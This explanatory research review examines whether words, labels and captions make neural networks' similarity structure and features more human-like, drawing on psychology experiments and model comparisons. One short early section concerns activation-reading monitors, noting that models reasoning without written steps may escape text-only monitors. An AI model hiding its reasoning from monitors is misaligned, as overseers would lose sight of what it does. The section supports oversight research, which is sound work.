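The target model beat a model almost nine times its size, most clearly on whole activations, and needed only 0.8% as much training data to match the method in the last row. But the target's close relative did about as well on the reference descriptions, and explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar internal representations and doesn't require anything like introspection. An automatic method generated the reference descriptions, which correlate only moderately with the true activations (43.3),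 so an explainer that matched them perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

### Monitors that read activations

These tools matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's text may therefore miss more of what it does. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

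## Testing whether the learned concepts match human ones

Training a network with words might make its categories more like a person's. This is plausible if words also help people form similar categories, which psychologists have tested with meaningless labels.

### Nonsense labels and human categories

The psychologist Gary Lupyan proposed the label-feedback hypothesis to explain how words could affect perception. Someone who hears "robin" while looking at many robins links the word most strongly to what the birds have in common, such as a red belly, and only weakly to what varies, such as the branch they sit on. Later, seeing a robin activates the word, which activates the features linked to it and moves the person's representation of that bird towards a typical robin. Two people who have learned the same word should therefore represent robins more similarly.

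Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, tested this prediction with two families of irregular shapes that people could easily tell apart without words. In a practice task, students saw a shape and then picked it out from a pair with one shape from each family. One group heard "a talp" or "a gek" with the first shape, depending on its family, and another heard white noise. The labels were redundant, and both groups got 98% of the trials right. A third group had no practice. All three groups then arranged 20 shapes on a screen, putting similar ones close together.

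The researchers measured how closely two people were aligned by correlating the distances each had left between the same pairs of shapes. They repeated the experiment online with distorted circles and squares, shapes that everyone already has names for.

| Group | Alignment, irregular shapes | Made exactly two clusters of irregular shapes, % | Alignment, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.11 | 20 | 0.21 |
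| Practice with noise | 0.12 | 33 | 0.27 |
| Practice with labels | 0.20 | 53 | 0.35 |

The labels did more than suggest how many clusters to make. With the irregular shapes, the labelled group still agreed more when the researchers compared only people who made exactly two clusters. The labelled group also left larger gaps between the families relative to the gaps within them. This accounted for the whole difference in alignment for the irregular shapes, but only part of it for circles and squares. In the first experiment, the labelled group spent longer on each practice trial, which might have explained the result, but in the second experiment it did not spend longer.

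The noise was the same for both families, so only the labelled group heard sounds that differed between the families. Two musical tones might have worked as well as two words. Suffill and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to compare words with other markers.

*Influence of language on perception and concept formation* (Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller, 2023) simulated a possible mechanism. Its neural networks imitate 12 areas of the human cortex and strengthen the connections between neurons that are active together. They learned ten concepts from three instances each. All three instances of a concrete concept, such as "hammer", activated some of the same neurons. Any two instances of an abstract concept, such as "democracy", also shared neurons, but no neuron was common to all three. During training, half of the networks also received a word with each instance,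 represented by a pattern of active neurons that was the same for all three instances of a concept. None received words in the test.

The networks barely separated the abstract concepts without words, but with words they separated them about as well as the concrete ones. In the central areas, words increased the distance between abstract concepts by 319% and between concrete ones by 147%. The size of these increases depends partly on the measure, which gives larger distances when more neurons are active. The word was also the only thing all three instances of an abstract concept shared, so the design almost guaranteed that it would help. Still, the simulation suggests that words will help most with categories whose members look least alike.

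### Three ways to measure agreement

In an odd-one-out test, people see three images and choose the one least like the other two, without having to name anything. A researcher gets a network's choice by finding the two images with the most similar vectors and taking the third. The THINGS collection contains 4.7 million human choices from about 12,000 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. Its makers used these choices to fit 66 numbers to each object, which researchers can use to estimate how similar people would find any two objects.

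People's choice of the odd one out depends on what other images they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. With a picture of a deer beside them, people chose the canoe as the odd one out, presumably because the other two images contain animals. A model that didn't use the deer picture chose the dog, which leaves the two vehicles together. Predictions of human choices became up to 15% more accurate when the extra picture could change how much each feature counted. A network with one fixed vector per image can therefore fail to match human choices even if it encodes all the right features.

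Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all the similarities in two systems at once:

1. Record the network's activation for each object.
2. For every pair of objects, compute a dissimilarity, usually 1 minus the correlation between the two activations.
3. Get human dissimilarities for the same pairs from ratings or odd-one-out choices.
4. Rank the pairs in each list from most to least alike, and correlate the two rankings.

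Suppose the objects are a robin, a goldfinch and a red teapot. The dissimilarities below are invented, with ranks in brackets.

| Pair | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and goldfinch | 0.2 (1) | 0.1 (1) | 0.7 (3) |
| Robin and teapot | 0.8 (2) | 0.4 (2) | 0.3 (1) |
| Goldfinch and teapot | 0.9 (3) | 0.5 (3) | 0.6 (2) |

With m pairs and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, the rank correlation is

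ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Network A ranks the pairs in the same order as people do, so every rank difference d is 0 and ρ is 1, although its numbers are about half as large as theirs. Network B seems to group by colour. Its rank differences are 2, −1 and −1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

Most of the roughly 1.7 million pairs that 1,854 objects form are of objects from different broad categories. A network can therefore score high by separating animals from vehicles, even if it confuses the animals with one another. RSA can also understate agreement. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, point out that a person and a model may use the same dimensions but weight them differently, which lowers the overall correlation. They asked several models to rate the similarity of 64,620 pairs of rock photographs, turned the ratings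 into positions in an eight-dimensional space, and rotated and stretched that space to fit the human one. The positions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correlated with the human positions at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but at only 0.32 for red-green hue. The hue correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers allowed ten dimensions, so the model's ratings did contain information about hue, but it was spread across more dimensions.

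The third approach is to compare errors and biases on a task. Sanders and colleagues used their spaces to predict how people would classify rocks after a training course. In a standard model of categorisation, the probability that someone assigns rock i to type J is its similarity to the examples of J as a share of its similarity to all the examples. Leaving out guessing and one other adjustment, this is

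P(J | i) = Σ_{j in J} exp(−c dᵢⱼ) / Σ_k exp(−c dᵢₖ)

where d is the distance between two rocks and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's classifications, including their mistakes, better than the space from people's own similarity ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human space was probably noisier. The result shows that the models' geometry is useful for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't make the models more human than people.

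People and machines can still make the same errors for different reasons, and on many tasks any competent learner makes the same errors. Comparing errors is most informative on tasks where people and machines ordinarily differ.

### Agents that learned from descriptions

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) built such a task on a 4 × 4 grid of red and white tiles. The player uncovers one tile at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few white ones as possible. A player who expects lines and simple shapes will do well on boards that contain them.

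To find out what people expect, the researchers hid one tile of a board and asked someone which colour would make the board follow a very simple rule. They passed the result to another person with a different tile hidden, repeated this many times, and kept the 500 boards that came up most often. They made control boards by replacing the people with a small network trained on the human boards, which predicted hidden tiles with over 99% accuracy. The control boards had similar statistics to the human ones, such as the number of red tiles, but no person had judged whether they followed a rule.

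People did better on the human boards, but an agent trained by trial and error on only human boards did better on the control boards. Kumar and colleagues then gave new agents a side objective of predicting a vector that summarised the whole board. The vector came from a different source for each agent.

| Source of the vector | Boards on which the agent did better |
|---|---|
| None | Control |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
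| Sentences listing the row and column of each red tile | Control |
| People's descriptions | Human |
| Programs made of basic drawing commands | No significant difference |
| Programs that could also reuse learned shapes | Human |

The sentences listing the tiles are the most useful control. They are in English and specify the board completely, yet they did not make the agent's bias more human, so neither extra text nor extra information explains the effect. Unlike these lists, people's descriptions named lines, shapes and letters. The second kind of program had similar abstractions, because the system that wrote the programs saved recurring sequences of commands as new commands. One of these drew a U shape that people also mentioned. Boards that people could describe briefly also had short programs of this kind.

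The comparison supports the use of human descriptions but shows that the abstractions in them mattered more than the English. A developer who already knows the right abstractions could write them into a program or a template, but human descriptions are useful when nobody has identified those abstractions.

The descriptions also made the agent slightly worse on the control boards than an agent with no side objective, so they had changed its expectations and not just improved its play. That suits someone who wants human-like behaviour, but it would be a drawback in a domain where human expectations are wrong. The grid has only 16 tiles, and Kumar and colleagues warn that collecting enough descriptions for a larger world could be too expensive.

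### From images alone to labels and captions

For photographs, much of the evidence comes from comparing trained models. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three with the same architecture. MoCo learned from images alone, ResNet-50 learned to predict category labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions. Averaged over three sets of objects, agreement with human similarity judgments was highest for CLIP, followed by ResNet-50 and then MoCo. The order stayed the same when the researchers removed what each model shared with the other two.

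In four sets of brain scans, CLIP also explained some activity in the brain's object-recognition areas that the other two models did not. This advantage was stronger in the left hemisphere, where most people process language. One interpretation is that language affects how people see. Another is that captions record relations people also learn without language, such as the one between hammers and hands.

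To distinguish between these, Chen and colleagues scanned 33 stroke patients while they looked at pictures of fruit and vegetables. The strokes had spared the visual areas but damaged their connections to language regions to varying degrees. The more intact the connection to one such region, the left angular gyrus, the better CLIP fitted the activity in the left visual areas (r = 0.41) and the worse MoCo did (r = −0.50). The matching connection in the right hemisphere showed no such pattern.

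This is better evidence that language has an influence than comparing models could provide, but it is a correlation among 33 people who saw 14 kinds of object. Connections to the other language regions showed no significant effect. The result also concerns human vision and doesn't show that a network needs captions to resemble it. Chen and colleagues describe language as neither necessary nor sufficient, since the visual areas of monkeys have much of the same organisation.

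CLIP's advantage is clearer on fine distinctions. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human*, first ran an ordinary similarity analysis on the THINGS objects, which hardly separated the training methods. The correlations were about 0.4 for most models trained on images alone or on labels, and about 0.5 for CLIP models. They then removed the objects' names and asked whether distances alone were enough to match each object in the human data with the same object in the network. Their method searches for the matching Γ that minimises

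Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. D holds the human distances, D′ the network's, and Γᵢₖ is the extent to which human object i goes with network object k. In the example of the robin, the goldfinch and the teapot, Network A would pass this test. Its teapot is the object far from both others, as in the human data, and its robin is the bird nearer the teapot.

Three CLIP models matched around 20% of the 1,854 objects correctly, and the best matched 26.2%. Guessing would match about 0.05%. Some label-trained models reached about 10%, and no model trained on images alone did better than chance. The search can settle on a poor matching, and at first many other label-trained and CLIP models also scored at chance. When the researchers took the best matching the search had found at any point, most of those models reached about 10%, while the best image-only model reached 1.46%.

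Some image-only models nevertheless grouped the objects into broad categories almost as people did, and they did this about as well as the label-trained models. A model can therefore learn much of the human division into animals, vehicles and food from images alone, while captions or labels seem to matter more for learning the relations within each group. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that the test may favour models trained on words, because choosing between three quite different objects encourages people to think about what the objects are instead of how they look.

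### Eight classes are enough for the broad structure

A much simpler training signal can outdo CLIP on broad similarity. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained new networks to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into as few as two classes. They made the classes as follows:

1. Run every photograph through an existing network, the source, and record its vectors.
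2. Find the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the next such direction, and so on.
3. Split the photographs at the median along each direction. Three splits give 2³, or eight, classes.
4. Train a new network from scratch to predict the class of each photograph.

A network trained on eight classes from CLIP agreed with the THINGS similarity judgments better than every finished model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3, a large image-only model. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. The network also beat an otherwise identical one trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories, and did so for 82% of the objects. Eight-class training on only 10,000 photographs beat 1,000-class training on the full set. The advantage over 1,000 classes also held for three more modern architectures.

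A possible reason is that training on 1,000 classes rewards a network for telling two breeds of dog apart but does little to make it represent dogs as more similar to cats than to lorries. With eight classes, most of the reward comes from making broad distinctions, which also dominate people's similarity judgments.

CLIP, however, learned from captions. Although a label that picks one of eight classes carries at most three bits, the captions may have shaped the boundaries between the classes, giving this network indirect help from words. Mehta and Bonner therefore tried other sources.

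| Source of the classes | Words or human categories behind them | Agreement with people, compared with 1,000-class training |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | Higher with 2 to 64 classes |
| AlexNet or a vision transformer | ImageNet's category labels | Higher with 2 to 64 classes |
| DINOv3 | None in its training signal | Higher with 8 to 64 classes, no clear difference with 2 or 4 |
| WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns | The nouns | Higher with 10 or more classes |
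| Natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor | Category names sorted by a language model and checked by people | Higher with 8 classes, slightly below CLIP's |

The DINOv3 classes are the best evidence that a network can get closer to human judgments without captions or category labels. They don't entirely remove the influence of words, because ImageNet's photographs were chosen to illustrate named categories, and a different collection might vary in other ways. The source of the classes also matters. Networks trained on classes based on raw pixels, which reflect brightness and crude layout, matched activity in the brain's object-recognition areas less well than an untrained network did.

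These results need not contradict those of Takahashi and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Mehta and Bonner used RSA, where the score depends mostly on getting broad categories right, and eight-class training teaches those categories. They report that the advantage holds within all ten object groups they examined, from animals to tools, but each animal's score is based on comparisons with every other object, most of which are not animals. An eight-class network might still be poor at judging which two animals are most alike. Restricting RSA to pairs within a group, or running the test without names, would show whether it is. Mehta and Bonner agree that recognising finer categories must require further learning.

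### Words, data, scale and labels

Words alone can't explain the order of MoCo, ResNet and CLIP, because CLIP also learned from far more images. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Aria Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model and an image-only model on the same collection. The CLIP-style model's advantage in matching brain activity shrank, and remained mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces. When Liu and colleagues compared CLIP and DINO on equal data, CLIP still grouped images more by type of object than DINO did. Captions therefore seem to have some effect of their own, but a smaller one than comparisons of finished models suggest.

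Takahashi and colleagues include a closer comparison for category labels. Some of their models exist in two versions with the same architecture and images, one trained on ImageNet's photographs alone and one that then also learned the photographs' labels. Two of these models matched objects only at chance before learning the labels and matched about 10% of them afterwards. The second version also trained for longer, but this evidence suggests that labels can produce a good part of the fine-grained agreement without any captions.

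Takahashi and colleagues count category labels as linguistic information. But during training, a label is just a number from 1 to 1,000, and the network never receives the word "robin" or learns how it relates to "bird". The labels supply a human decision about which photographs belong together, the same kind of information that the nonsense words supplied in the sorting experiment.

Scale seems to explain only some of the differences between models. The three CLIP models that did best at matching objects without names had learned from smaller collections than several that did worse, though the unreliable search makes this weak evidence. On the rock photographs, larger models tended to agree more with people. Models that answered in text did best, followed by CLIP's image encoders and then image classifiers. This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of words either, because the text-answering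 models gave ratings when asked, while the researchers calculated similarity from the other models' vectors.

No study here varies all these factors together. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on the same photographs four times, with full captions, 1,000 numbered labels, eight classes or no labels, and score each version on broad and fine distinctions.

### Human-like similarity and interpretable features

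A network can group objects as people do and still have features that people can't understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested how well people could understand the features of six image networks. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders and, for each one, showed participants nine images that strongly activated it, with heatmaps of where it responded. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 377 participants. In the table, a pointing score of 50 is chance, and the last column measures how similarly people described the same feature.

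| Network | Training signal | Pointing score | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The features of CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on captions, scored as less interpretable than those of ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labels. The networks also differ in training data, so the table doesn't show that captions make features harder to understand. People's confidence was a poor indicator of interpretability, since they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, which came last on both measures.

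The researchers then looked for properties associated with interpretability. One was agreement with people on broad similarity. On the THINGS judgments, this agreement had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the pointing score and with two measures of the descriptions. A second collection of broad judgments showed the same tendency, but not significantly. Interpretability was most closely associated with how small an area of the image each feature responded to (0.82 to 0.99). It was not associated with accuracy at classifying or segmenting images, or with agreement with people on fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are.

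With only six networks, one unusual model can change such a correlation greatly, and broad agreement may just be common in networks whose features respond to small areas. Mehta and Bonner's networks would allow a better test, because the eight-class and 1,000-class versions differ only in their labels. If people also found the eight-class network's features easier to locate and describe, broad agreement would be a more convincing cause of interpretability.
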